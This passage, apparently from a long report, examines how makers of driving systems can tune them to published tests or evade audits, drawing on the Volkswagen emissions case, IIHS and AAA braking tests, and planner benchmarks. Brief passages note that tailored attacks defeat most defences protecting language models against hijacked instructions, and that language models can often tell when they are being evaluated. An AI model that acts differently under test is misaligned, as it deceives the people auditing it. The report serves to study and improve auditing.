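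The experiments used four kinds of simple model and three tables of data about people, the largest with 22,268 rows. More flexible models were generally harder to audit. On the two larger tables, the versions that predicted best were fairly inflexible, so an honest company would be easy to audit. But a company that wanted to evade the audit could choose a more flexible version, usually losing less than one percentage point of accuracy.

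The theorem assumes a finite list of cases that both sides know. Driving is very different, because a car responds to a continuous stream of images and its actions affect what it senses next. The theorem also describes what a determined company could do, not what a normally trained recogniser will do. If such a recogniser reads 190 of 200 stop signs correctly, it will probably read most similar signs correctly too, though no theorem guarantees it.

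A small software change is harder for an auditor to notice in a car than on a web platform, because a platform's answers are easy to check again, while a car's runs vary anyway. Makers also have good reasons to update a car's software after an audit. However, the theorem assumes black-box access, and an auditor who can inspect the model could check whether the cars on sale run the version that passed. Godinot and colleagues argue that regulators need more than black-box access.

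The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues considers a company that falsifies its answers during the audit. With 400 questions divided equally between two groups, it can hide a disparity of 0.01 by changing two answers. The auditor could include some questions whose true answers it already knows. With 20 such questions that the company can't recognise, the chance of catching the two false answers is only

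$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2}{400}\right)^{20} \approx 10\%$$

Godinot and colleagues propose making the company answer a larger pool of questions without telling it which ones count. To cheat, the company would have to falsify more answers, which would make it easier to catch.

Independent information also helps auditors. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) finds that an auditor's own labelled data limits how much a company can conceal, provided the company does not know its contents. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) shows that an auditor with only one source of answers cannot detect manipulation beyond a certain rate, however many questions they ask. For cars, the auditor could get a second source by buying a vehicle anonymously and comparing it with the one the maker supplied.

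### When preparation becomes harmful

Test designers often want makers to prepare for their tests. If a maker learns from a published test that its car brakes too late for cyclists at night, and fixes the problem, the test has made the road safer. Keeping the test secret would have delayed the fix. When the test cases are a good sample of situations on the road, most changes that raise the score will also improve the driving.

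To separate useful preparation from tuning, an auditor needs two scores. Let $K$ be the share of cases that the car passes on the known test. Let $F$ be the share that it passes on fresh cases, which come from the road conditions the test is meant to represent and which nobody used during development. If engineering work changes the scores by $\Delta K$ and $\Delta F$, the maker has tuned the car to the test when

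$$\Delta K > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta K > \Delta F$$

A small amount of tuning may not matter. It becomes harmful if $F$ falls, because the car drives worse, or if the car passes only because $K$ overstates its quality, which means $K \ge t > F$ for a pass mark $t$. In the invented examples below, the car starts at 85% on both scores and the pass mark is 90%.

| What the engineers did | $K$ afterwards | $F$ afterwards | Judgement |
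|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed a general weakness | 93% | 93% | Useful preparation |
| Fixed a weakness, with extra work on the known cases | 95% | 91% | Some tuning, but the car deserves to pass |
| Improved only the known cases | 93% | 85% | Harmful, because the car should have failed |
| Improved the known cases at the expense of others | 93% | 82% | Harmful, because the car now drives worse |

A pedestrian is in equal danger whether the maker cheated on the test or the model learned a shortcut, though the maker's intent matters when an authority decides on a penalty.

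The fresh cases have to come from the road. If a second proving-ground test uses the same dummies on the same platforms, a car that brakes for the platforms will do equally well in both tests. The fresh cases should also include every condition the test claims to cover, such as snow.

Chance can also produce a gap. With 200 cases in each set and a true pass rate of 90%, the standard error of the difference is about three percentage points, so a gap of five points could easily be luck. An auditor would need about 1,800 cases in each set to distinguish a gap of two points from chance.

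Even a gap too large for chance does not prove tuning, because the fresh cases may be harder. That may be why scores fell on the new ImageNet test even though researchers found little sign of overuse. An auditor can allow for this by running both tests on cars whose makers could not have prepared for the known test, such as cars designed before it came out. If those cars score three points lower on the fresh cases and a new car scores eight points lower, tuning is a likely explanation for the extra five points.

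## Systems that passed a known test and failed outside it

Few published cases include all the evidence an auditor would need to prove that a maker tuned a system to a test. In most, the system did well on a known test and worse elsewhere, which could mean either that the maker tuned the car to the test or that the new conditions were harder. The two clearest cases involve ordinary engineering rather than trained models, but in both the motives are on record.

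### Volkswagen's software and the one-sided cars

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 in the US with software that could detect an official emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the 2.0-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and the 3.0-litre cars up to nine times.

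Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the 2015 violation notice, which lists the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the barometric pressure among the software's inputs. A car on laboratory rollers follows a fixed schedule of speeds and nobody turns the steering wheel, so the software could identify the test from a few readings. Intent is not in doubt, since Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

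The other case, a crash test, involved no deception. In 2012 IIHS, the insurers' research body, began crashing cars into a barrier that overlaps only a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side. Such a crash mostly bypasses the main front structure. Thirteen manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned the top rating, "good". IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes the same kind of crash, run at 40 mph on the passenger's side, for seven small SUVs with that rating. Only one would have earned "good" on that side, while three would have earned "acceptable", two "marginal" and one, the Toyota RAV4, "poor". The structure intruded up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin than it had on the driver's side, and a door came open.

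A mirror-image crash is about as hard as the original, so difficulty explains little of the gap. Cars are slightly asymmetrical because the parts that hold the pedals and steering wheel also brace the driver's footwell, and IIHS attributes the small differences in two of the models to normal variation. But the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue, which had visible structural differences between their two sides, did worst.

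IIHS also ran an older test, in which the barrier overlaps 40% of the front, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and one other car, and both did well. Many models sold worldwide also face that test on the right-hand side in countries that drive on the left, whereas only IIHS ran the small overlap test. The RAV4 therefore protected both sides well in the test that makers expected on either side, but protected the driver's side better in the test they expected only there. Two cars are a small sample, but an auditor of driving software would want a comparison much like this one.

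IIHS had encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles sooner. This was sensible because every car has a driver and many have no front passenger. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars rated "good" were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Makers had engineered for a published test, which benefited drivers but left passengers waiting for the same improvements. IIHS later developed a virtually identical test for the passenger side (IIHS, 2017).

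### Automatic braking at higher speeds

Automatic emergency braking slows or stops a car when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. It uses cameras, radar or both. Makers rarely publish how their systems recognise what is ahead, but trained models are now the usual way to interpret camera images. Tests of automatic braking are therefore more relevant to learned driving systems than the emissions and crash tests are.

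AAA, the US motoring club, tested four popular 2022 models for *Automatic Emergency Braking Performance in the Context of Common Crash Scenarios* (2022). The official test speeds were then 12 and 25 mph, according to AAA's *Braking Bad Automatic Emergency Braking Absent When You Need It Most* (2022). AAA drove each car towards a stationary soft dummy car in its lane, five times at 30 mph and five times at 40 mph.

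| Car | Collisions avoided at 30 mph | Collisions avoided at 40 mph | Where braking began, 30 mph / 40 mph | Average impact speed in the 40 mph collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet Equinox | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 11.6 m / 16.5 m | 22.5 mph |
| Ford Explorer | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 13.4 m / 18.7 m | 8.2 mph |
| Honda CR-V | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 16.2 m / 25.7 m | 9.5 mph |
| Toyota RAV4 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 16.2 m / 24.0 m | 32.1 mph |

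Altogether the cars avoided the dummy in 17 of 20 runs at 30 mph but in only 6 of 20 at 40 mph. A fall like that, just above the official speeds, looks like tuning. AAA's measurements suggest a duller explanation for at least one car. A car that brakes with constant deceleration $a$ from speed $v$ needs a distance of

$$b = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At the deceleration AAA recorded, the Explorer needed about 11.1 metres to stop from 30 mph. It began braking 13.4 metres from the dummy, so it stopped in time. From 40 mph it needed about 19.3 metres but began braking at 18.7, so it hit the dummy at low speed in every run. It detected the dummy each time and braked as hard as it had at 30 mph. But stopping distance grows with the square of speed, and the car began braking only 40% farther away.

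That does not entirely clear Ford of tuning to the tests. Somebody chose a braking point that left a comfortable margin at the speeds in the official tests but was slightly too late at 40 mph. But braking earlier would probably mean braking more often for drivers who were about to steer around the obstacle, so an engineer who had never heard of the tests might have made the same choice. Only the maker's development records could show whether the tests influenced it.

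The RAV4, by contrast, failed only one of its five runs at that speed. In that run it began braking at about the usual point but slowed by less than 8 mph before the impact. A test with one or two runs would most likely have missed the failure.

AAA also staged two kinds of crash at junctions. In one, another car crossed the test car's path at a right angle, and in the other, the test car turned left in front of oncoming traffic. Every run ended in a collision, and the system did nothing to soften it. In the crashes between two passenger vehicles that AAA's researchers analysed, these two types caused about 43% of injuries, compared with 36% for rear-end crashes. No official test covered junctions, and the systems may never have been meant to handle them. If so, the makers did not game the tests, and the fault lies in the tests themselves, which AAA complains are written "around known system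 capabilities". Such a test is as uninformative as one that makers have tuned their cars to pass, and a buyer who sees automatic emergency braking listed as standard cannot tell which kind the system passed.

Two years later, AAA's *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024) compared three 2024 models with versions of the same models from 2017 and 2018. Between 12 and 35 mph, the older cars avoided 51% of collisions and the new ones avoided all of them. AAA then tried four of the cars at 45 mph, which is faster than such tests usually go, and three avoided the dummy. At 55 mph none did. The improvement therefore extended somewhat beyond the usual test speeds, as one would expect if makers had improved the braking generally. From 2029 a federal rule will require new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph.

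### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

Clothing is a less obvious thing to vary in a test than speed, because people see a reflective jacket at night more easily than a dark one. In its standard pedestrian tests, IIHS dressed its dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests in which researchers changed the outfit and the street lighting and drove three 2023 models towards a crossing dummy at 25 mph. The table gives the average share of that speed the two weaker cars lost before reaching the dummy, with their headlights on low beam. Lux measures illumination, and federal guidance recommends 20 lux for crossings.

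| Car and added light | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on the limbs | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the CX-5 in 88%. In 20 lux of light, the CX-5 slowed by 84% for a dummy dressed in black but did not slow for the same dummy with reflective strips. The strips resembled those on roadworkers' clothing, so the people most exposed to traffic at night may be among the hardest for such a system to detect.

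Tuning to the test dummy's clothing can't fully explain these results. With low beams and no street lighting, the CR-V did not slow for the dummy in black either, although that outfit is close to the standard one and the car had earned the second-best rating, "advanced", at night. With high beams, it slowed by 40%. The failures are also less regular than would be expected from a system tuned to one outfit. The CR-V did better for a dummy in white under 10 lux than under 20, and the CX-5 did slightly worse for it as the light increased.

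IIHS does not know why the two cars struggled, and it accuses neither maker of anything. David Kidd, who wrote the study, thinks the moving strips probably confused the sensors. The CX-5 had no night-time rating, so it had not passed the relevant test. The third car, a Subaru Forester, had the top rating, "superior", and stopped in time in every run but one, in which it still lost more than 80% of its speed. Of the two rated cars, the one with the higher rating also did better under conditions the rating had not covered, but two cars are too few to support a general conclusion.

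A second set of tests suggests that the problem extends beyond the Honda and the Mazda. In AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), four cars drove at 25 mph towards a dummy in a high-visibility outfit like those emergency crews wear. They avoided it in 95% of daytime runs, but at night the outfit helped some cars and caused a complete loss of detection in others. AAA also repeated its 2019 night test with the dummy in ordinary clothing. The cars avoided it in 60% of runs, whereas none had in 2019.

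IIHS crash statistics show that pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads. The estimate comes from earlier research, so it mostly describes older cars than the ones in these tests. Carmakers have since been working to improve the systems' performance in the dark because ratings now emphasize it. If the next estimate shows a benefit on dark roads, that will be a good sign that preparing for the night test has also helped pedestrians.

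### Speed-limit displays on real roads

European rules require new cars to read speed limits and warn the driver. This gives a rare chance to compare official approval, star ratings and an independent road trial of the same function. The function resembles the running example of the sign recogniser, except that cars may combine the camera with map data. To be approved, a system must show the correct limit over at least 90% of a 250-mile drive and be able to display a new limit within two seconds of the sign.

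Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, drove three cars for just over 4,500 miles on varied roads. It scored the drives by the official measure, the share of the distance with the right speed limit on display, and by the share of limit changes after which the display was right. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by limit change |
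|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

All three cars cleared the official 90% on ordinary roads, so in one sense they did not fail outside the test at all. The gap comes entirely from the scoring. Let $D$ be the share of distance with the right limit, $q$ the share of changes displayed correctly, and $r$ the average distance for which a wrong limit stays up, divided by the average distance between changes. If every error starts at a change, then

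$$1 - D = (1 - q)\,r$$

The value of $r$ is about 0.34 for the MG, 0.17 for the BMW and 0.12 for the Tesla. The errors were therefore short compared with the usual stretch between signs, either because the car soon corrected itself or because the missed limits applied to short stretches of road. Those short stretches may be the important ones. A 300-metre 20 mph zone outside a school makes up less than 0.1% of a 250-mile drive, so a car could show the wrong limit in a hundred such zones and still pass on distance if it made no other mistakes.

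No one has shown that any maker exploited this. A maker would have to do very little to exploit it, because the official measure already gives more credit for reading the limit correctly along a long stretch of motorway than through a village. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, Yousif Al-Ani, blames the Tesla's errors on weak map data in the countryside and on LED signs. He proposes requiring cars to identify at least 90% of limit changes correctly, which only the BMW among the three cars would have achieved. IOTA's *Regulatory gap affecting intelligent speed assist performance* (2026) summarises Thatcham's complaint as being about the approval rules more than the cars.

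Euro NCAP's earlier ratings obscured this difference. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, Euro NCAP gave the MG four stars and the BMW 5 Series, which includes the i5, five. It described the speed assistance of both as "adequate", though the MG got more than two and a half times as many limit changes wrong as the BMW. Stars summarise the whole car, including crash protection, so they reveal little about sign reading. Euro NCAP's check also used a route of only 100 km until 2025, according to its *On-road driving*.

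### Planners that scored well without looking

Among learned planners, the best-known failure of a test happened in research, where a model that could not see the road did well. nuScenes is a public collection of recorded drives from Boston and Singapore. In the usual open-loop test, a planner receives a moment from a recording and proposes a path for the next few seconds, and the tester measures how far the path strays from the one the human driver took. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the proposed position at step $t$ and $p_t$ the recorded one, the average error over $T$ steps is

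$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert$$

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network on the car's own recent motion and a simple command such as "turn left", without camera or lidar data. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used sensors, though those planners did better on a separate measure of collisions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, attributed the network's low error partly to the dataset, because the car is driving straight on in nearly three-quarters of nuScenes.

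An invented example shows how little dangerous moments can count in a planner's average error. A car is travelling at 10 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out, and the human driver brakes at 4 metres per second squared. A planner that proposes to keep the same speed would have hit the pedestrian. Its predicted position is wrong by 2 metres after one second, 8 after two and 17.5 after three, an average of about 9 metres. If such moments make up one in a hundred test cases and the planner is exactly right in the rest, its average error is about 9 centimetres, which would look excellent.

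The usual remedy is to let the planner drive in a simulator. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared both kinds of test on another dataset, nuPlan, and found that they favoured different planners. The best open-loop results came from a model that was given the centre line of its lane but no information about other vehicles, while in closed-loop driving simple hand-written rules performed better than the learned planners. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator, tested a sensorless planner like Zhai's and found that it completed none of the 220 routes successfully.

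Closed-loop tests catch the blind planner, but planners can overfit to these tests too. Bench2Drive has 44 types of situation with five routes each, and the training data cover the same 44 types, so a new route only puts a familiar type of situation in a new place. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built a planner that ranked among the best on this benchmark, then altered its inputs to see how it reacted. They report in *PlanT 2.0* that it had overfitted to a fixed set of the expert's paths and learned shortcuts from the expert's rigid habits. They also found that it understood scenes poorly because the training data contained few kinds of obstacle.

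None of these failures was deliberate. Researchers trained on the data they had and reported the scores the field had agreed to compare. No one yet has a good estimate of how much worse planners with strong closed-loop scores perform in a real city, because few of them have driven in one.

### Defences that fell to attacks made for them

The same failure has a longer history in security testing. From the mid-2010s, researchers published many defences meant to protect image recognisers against evasion, and these often scored well against the standard attacks of the day. Other researchers then designed an attack for each defence, and the scores collapsed.

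Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explained much of this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Standard white-box attacks use a model's gradients to search for inputs it gets wrong. Many defences made the gradients useless for this search without fixing the model's mistakes, so the attack failed and the tester recorded the defence as a success. Of nine defences accepted at one leading conference that year, seven relied on this effect. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other in part. The two defences that held both trained the model on attacked images.

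Inventors of defences were supposed to learn to attack their own work with its design in mind. Many began to do so, but it helped less than one might hope, because people are not good at breaking something they want to work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen newer defences they tested, even though the inventors had tried attacks of this sort.

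The same pattern has since appeared in language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined twelve recent defences against harmful or hijacked instructions. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The position is better for image recognisers, because standard attack suites are stronger than they were and training on attacked images gives real but partial protection against alterations within the size limit used in training.

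These experiments tested models on their own rather than in cars. A car may resist an attack for other reasons, as the four cars in the rooftop tests by Wang and colleagues mostly did. But an auditor who tests a maker's new defence only against published attacks is using the same method that misled researchers for years. The maker's sincerity is not evidence that the defence works, since the inventors of the broken defences had mostly acted in good faith too.

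### Image tests that survived heavy use

A known test does not always stop being useful, even after years of heavy reuse. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built the new test sets that Mania and colleagues drew on. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 pictures and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet ones. But each gain on the old test went with an even larger gain on the new one. If the gains had come from overfitting to the reused test, they would have been smaller on the new one.

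*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined over a hundred competitions on the site Kaggle. Kaggle shows competitors their scores on one hidden test set throughout the contest and decides the winner on another, which it uses only once. The two scores mostly agreed, with little sign of substantial overfitting.

This is good evidence against the worry that developers make a test unreliable by using it too often. It is much weaker evidence about how a car will handle pedestrians in reflective strips. Researchers made the rebuilt collections as similar to the originals as they could, and the competitions drew both hidden sets from the same source. A new kind of clothing would come from outside that source. The rebuilt ImageNet is a little alarming here too, since accuracy fell by more than ten points even though the researchers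 had tried to change nothing. Carmakers also have far more money at stake in a test than most of these researchers did.

### Whether anyone has tuned a learned system to an audit

Nobody has publicly shown that a maker tuned a learned driving system to a regulator's audit. The closest evidence is testimony about a consumer rating. Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up* (2025) quotes Adriano Palao, Euro NCAP's technical manager for driver assistance, whose team began to vary its own tests. They moved the car slightly to one side, or put another vehicle next to the target in a scene that was supposed to be empty. Palao says these changes had a "tremendous effect", and that some makers had been "sub-optimising their systems to perform well in our tests", while others took a thorough approach aimed at real roads.

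Palao is in a good position to know, and as an official who runs a rating scheme, he has little to gain by admitting that makers can beat it, except perhaps support for the new version he was there to explain. But he names no maker and gives no figures. A shortcut or plain fragility would also produce a large effect from a small change, so the results he describes don't by themselves establish what the engineers intended. The Australian site Carsales quotes a blunter complaint from the rating side, that makers had fitted lane keeping "just to get the points", but this too comes without data.

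Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading language models can tell a test from ordinary use well above chance, though less reliably than people. No published study appears to have observed this ability in a driving model.

The lack of a proven case is weak evidence that makers don't tune their systems to the test. Volkswagen's software went undetected for years, although emissions on the road differed by as much as fortyfold and anyone with the right instrument could have measured the difference. A braking system that does somewhat better with the standard dummy than with a real pedestrian would be much harder to catch. Euro NCAP's comparisons of the same car with and without small changes to the scene are probably the best evidence anyone holds. Publishing them for each maker would show whether Palao's remark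 applies to one or two companies or to half the industry.

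## Hidden tests, safety cases and monitoring after approval

Makers can only tune a car to a test they know something about, so the obvious remedy is to tell them less. Fernández Llorca et al. want audit tests kept out of public view and say an audit must use tests the maker did not use in training. They want to prevent overfitting to a specific attack, but they don't object to developers attacking their own models, which can make the models more robust.

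An auditor can keep a test secret more easily than it can ensure the maker hasn't trained on it, because both may take their attacks from the same small public libraries. To rule this out, the auditor needs the maker's record of the attacks it used in training. If the maker has used a whole library, the auditor has to write a new attack, which may contain errors.

### Where secrecy works

An auditor can test a sign recogniser in secret by running the model on the auditor's own computer. If the model stays on the maker's computers, the maker can see every picture the auditor submits. Tests on a proving ground are even less secret, because the car's cameras film them. After one run, the maker may be able to look up where the dummy was, how fast it moved and what it wore. Physical test cases are therefore secret for one use at most, and even digital ones become less useful if makers keep receiving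 scores.

A maker can also fairly expect to know what standard its car must meet. A rule can state the standard without revealing the test, much as learner drivers know the traffic laws but not the examiner's route. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) takes this approach for fully automated vehicles that operate within a set area, drive a set route or park themselves.

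One of its rules concerns a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian who moves into the car's path. Let $v$ be the speed at which the car is closing in, and $T$ the time left before a collision if neither changes speed. The car must avoid the collision whenever

$$T > \frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

For most vehicles, the Commission assumes braking of $\beta = 6$ metres per second squared, a delay of $\rho = 0.1$ seconds before the brakes act, and another $\tau = 0.3$ seconds before they act fully. The car must therefore cope with a gap of 0.94 seconds at 30 km/h and 1.64 seconds at 60 km/h. This requirement applies in all weather, but only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

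A maker can know this formula by heart and still not know whether the authority will test at 30 km/h or 47. The authority may also choose situations that are not on the regulation's list. Suppose that a car fails in 5% of the situations covered by a rule, none of which appears in the usual test. The usual test will never find the fault. An authority that draws $n$ situations at random will find it with probability

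$$1 - 0.95^n$$

which is 40% for ten runs and 95% for 59. Random choice removes the maker's advantage, but an authority that can afford only ten runs will probably still miss the fault.

When a test covers a range of conditions, developers can still tune a car to whatever the test holds fixed. The formula varies speed and timing but not the dummy's clothing, which affected how the Honda and the Mazda reacted in the IIHS night tests. The regulation specifies only a "pedestrian", so an authority may dress the dummy as a roadworker. But it also allows Euro NCAP's scenarios to be used as guidance for showing that a car meets the rules on pedestrians and cyclists. If an authority short of time relies on those scenarios, the car will again be tested on published ones.

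Euro NCAP has a further difficulty because it has to compare cars. Suppose two equally good cars each pass 90% of all possible scenes, and each is tested on its own random set of 20. Their scores will often differ by ten points by chance, and one car could lose a star as a result. Giving every car the same 20 scenes would be fairer, but makers whose cars are tested later in the year could learn which scenes the earlier cars faced. The 2026 protocols keep the standard scenes and add variations around them, an approach similar to the trials Palao described. This is a sensible compromise if makers cannot predict which variation their car will get.

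Secret tests are harder for outsiders to trust, because secrecy can hide an auditor's carelessness or leniency. An authority could reduce this problem by publishing its list of cases after testing. Before testing, it would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code computed from the list that does not reveal it. Anyone could later check that the authority had not swapped cases to suit a maker, and judge whether the cases were hard enough. Makers could use the old cases to improve their cars, but the authority would need a new list each time. For attacks on models, it should publish only the kind and strength of each attack, since full details would help attackers.

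### How an assessor challenges a safety case

No authority can confirm by testing that a new car meets the Commission's safety level. The regulation suggests a target of one death per ten million hours of operation. A fleet would have to drive 30 million hours without a death to support that figure with 95% confidence. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that China and the US together had 8,000 robotaxis in 2025. If all of them drove ten hours a day, they would take just over a year to reach 30 million hours. Much of the evidence for a car's safety before approval therefore has to come from a safety case.

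An assessor's job is to find where the evidence does not fully support the claim. The table gives an example for the stop-sign recogniser, using invented evidence.

| Claim | Evidence offered | Question for the maker |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser reads stop signs reliably | 98% of 20,000 photographs labelled correctly | Where do the photographs come from, and how many versions did you try? |
| An occasional wrong label does no harm | 5,000 simulated approaches | What happens if a false sign enters the car's memory once? |
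| The simulator is realistic | Close agreement with 50 track runs | Did any run include rain, low sun or an altered sign? |
| Attacks on signs are unlikely | No attack on record | How many crash images did you examine for tampering? |

The assessor can challenge a safety case without proving that the car is dangerous. If the maker has no good answer, it must find more evidence or claim less, for instance by excluding heavy rain from the conditions in which the car may drive.

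Under the EU regulation, the approval authority or its technical service uses spot checks to see whether the safety argument is "understandable and logical" and whether the maker's tests cover enough. The maker can keep its detailed hazard analysis on its own premises, but it must retain the analysis for ten years after production ends and let the authority inspect it. Keeping the analysis on site protects trade secrets, but independent experts cannot check the authority's judgement without seeing the same material.

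Some of the regulation's requirements can help assessors examine attacks. The maker's analysis must cover intentional tampering and foreseeable misuse by other road users, so an assessor can ask about the traffic cone on the bonnet. The authority must also check how the car reacts to a fault in an individual unit, by feeding in the signals that a faulty unit would produce. An auditor could similarly feed wrong sign labels to the rest of the car, but the Commission intended the check for broken parts, so the auditor would have to add the errors that an attacker might cause.

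Assessors need to check the simulator itself because simulation can supply so much of the evidence. The EU regulation requires makers to show that their simulator matches reality closely enough for its purpose, and lets the authority run physical tests to check. A late amendment to the UN rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), proposed that makers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Assessors could use this documentation to decide where to look first. For example, if a maker states that its simulator does not model wet road signs, simulated results in rain are weak evidence that the system can recognise signs in those conditions.

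### The objection that this audits documents

A safety case is written by people who want approval, and a company with good writers can make a weak car look safe. Waymo uses a safety case when it approves each release, yet its cars still drove past stopped school buses. If a case never mentions school buses, the assessor may not think of them either. The assessor also depends on the maker for most of the facts and has far less time than the team that wrote the case.

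A good assessor, however, uses the maker's documents to choose tests. The Commission requires the authority to verify that makers have implemented the design and processes they describe, and to request tests on points that arise from the assessment. If a maker writes that its car avoids blocking priority vehicles, the assessor can ask what the car does after stopping behind a school bus, then put a bus on the track. An unannounced proving-ground test might never have included a school bus, so the documents improve testing in this respect.

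This reply works only if the authority runs or at least witnesses the tests. If it just reads the maker's results, the objection stands, since Volkswagen's diesel cars also did well in official tests. An assessor whom the maker chooses and pays also has a reason to avoid difficult questions. Readers can judge an audit only if its scope and findings are public, because "independently audited" could mean that the assessor examined how the car behaves around children or only how the company files documents.

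### What the law requires in late 2026

The new UN rules also rely on a safety case. Makers must show that a vehicle is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The EU regulation instead requires that risk be no higher than with manually driven vehicles in comparable situations. The UN standard is stricter as written but harder to check, since nobody has a crash rate for careful drivers alone.

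| Place | Main rule for automated driving | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in the 1958 agreement | UN Regulation No. 185 | Awaiting the end of the objection period in January 2027 |
| Countries in the 1998 agreement | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted in June 2026, but each country must write it into its own law |
| European Union | Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 |
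| United States | No federal safety rule specific to automated driving as of May 2026 | Self-certification and crash reporting |
| Great Britain | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Much of it depends on detailed regulations |

The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft regulation on 30 July 2026. It becomes law after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. More than half of the parties voted in June and all of those supported the draft, so a defeat seems unlikely. No vehicle can be approved under the regulation until the regulation takes effect, so there are no monitoring results yet.

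Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals. This saves makers from repeating the same tests, but a car approved by mistake in one country can go on the road in many others. A maker would also have good reason to apply to the least demanding authority. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Switzerland asked whether the draft's provision on the competencies of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that receive an approval from elsewhere, and the UK's representative said it would apply only to those that grant one.

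Common guidance should narrow such differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance for manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies on the evidence the rules require. The drafters expected to refine it for a session in September 2026. In May, the group still had work to do on software updates and the practical side of monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For learned systems, these may matter more than the first approval, because the model the authority examined may soon be replaced.

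The EU's March amendment removed the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking a maker can get approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). Car parks are a cautious place to start because speeds are low and layouts are known, but under the 2022 regulation makers are expected to pay special attention to children and prams there.

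The EU's AI Act applies to cars less directly. Fernández Llorca et al. explain that the Commission has to add the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include data quality, robustness and record-keeping, to the vehicle rules through later acts. Those acts will need to define "safety component". EU machinery law uses the term for a part that the machine could run without, such as an emergency stop. That definition would exclude the sign recogniser, because an automated car needs to read signs to drive.

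The US government published the global text for comment in January and voted for it in June. According to a Federal Register notice, each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and to give written notice if it decides it can't. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes the agency's research on how 81 existing safety standards apply to unconventional vehicles. Until the US adopts a rule on automated driving, self-certification continues to apply.

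British law uses a standard similar to the UN's. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame.

The new UN framework doesn't cover driver assistance, including the systems behind most of Tesla's reported crashes, even though these may use much the same trained models as automated cars. UN Regulation No. 171 covers some driver assistance systems separately, but according to EUR-Lex, it applies in the EU only if a manufacturer chooses to fit such a system.

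### Monitoring cars after approval

Monitoring can expose wrong assumptions in a safety case if someone compares what happens on the road with what the maker predicted. The EU regulation requires the maker to show each year that the cars' safety record is consistent with the assessment made before sale, and to explain how it has dealt with any significant new problem. Reporting deadlines depend on the event.

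| Event | Deadline |
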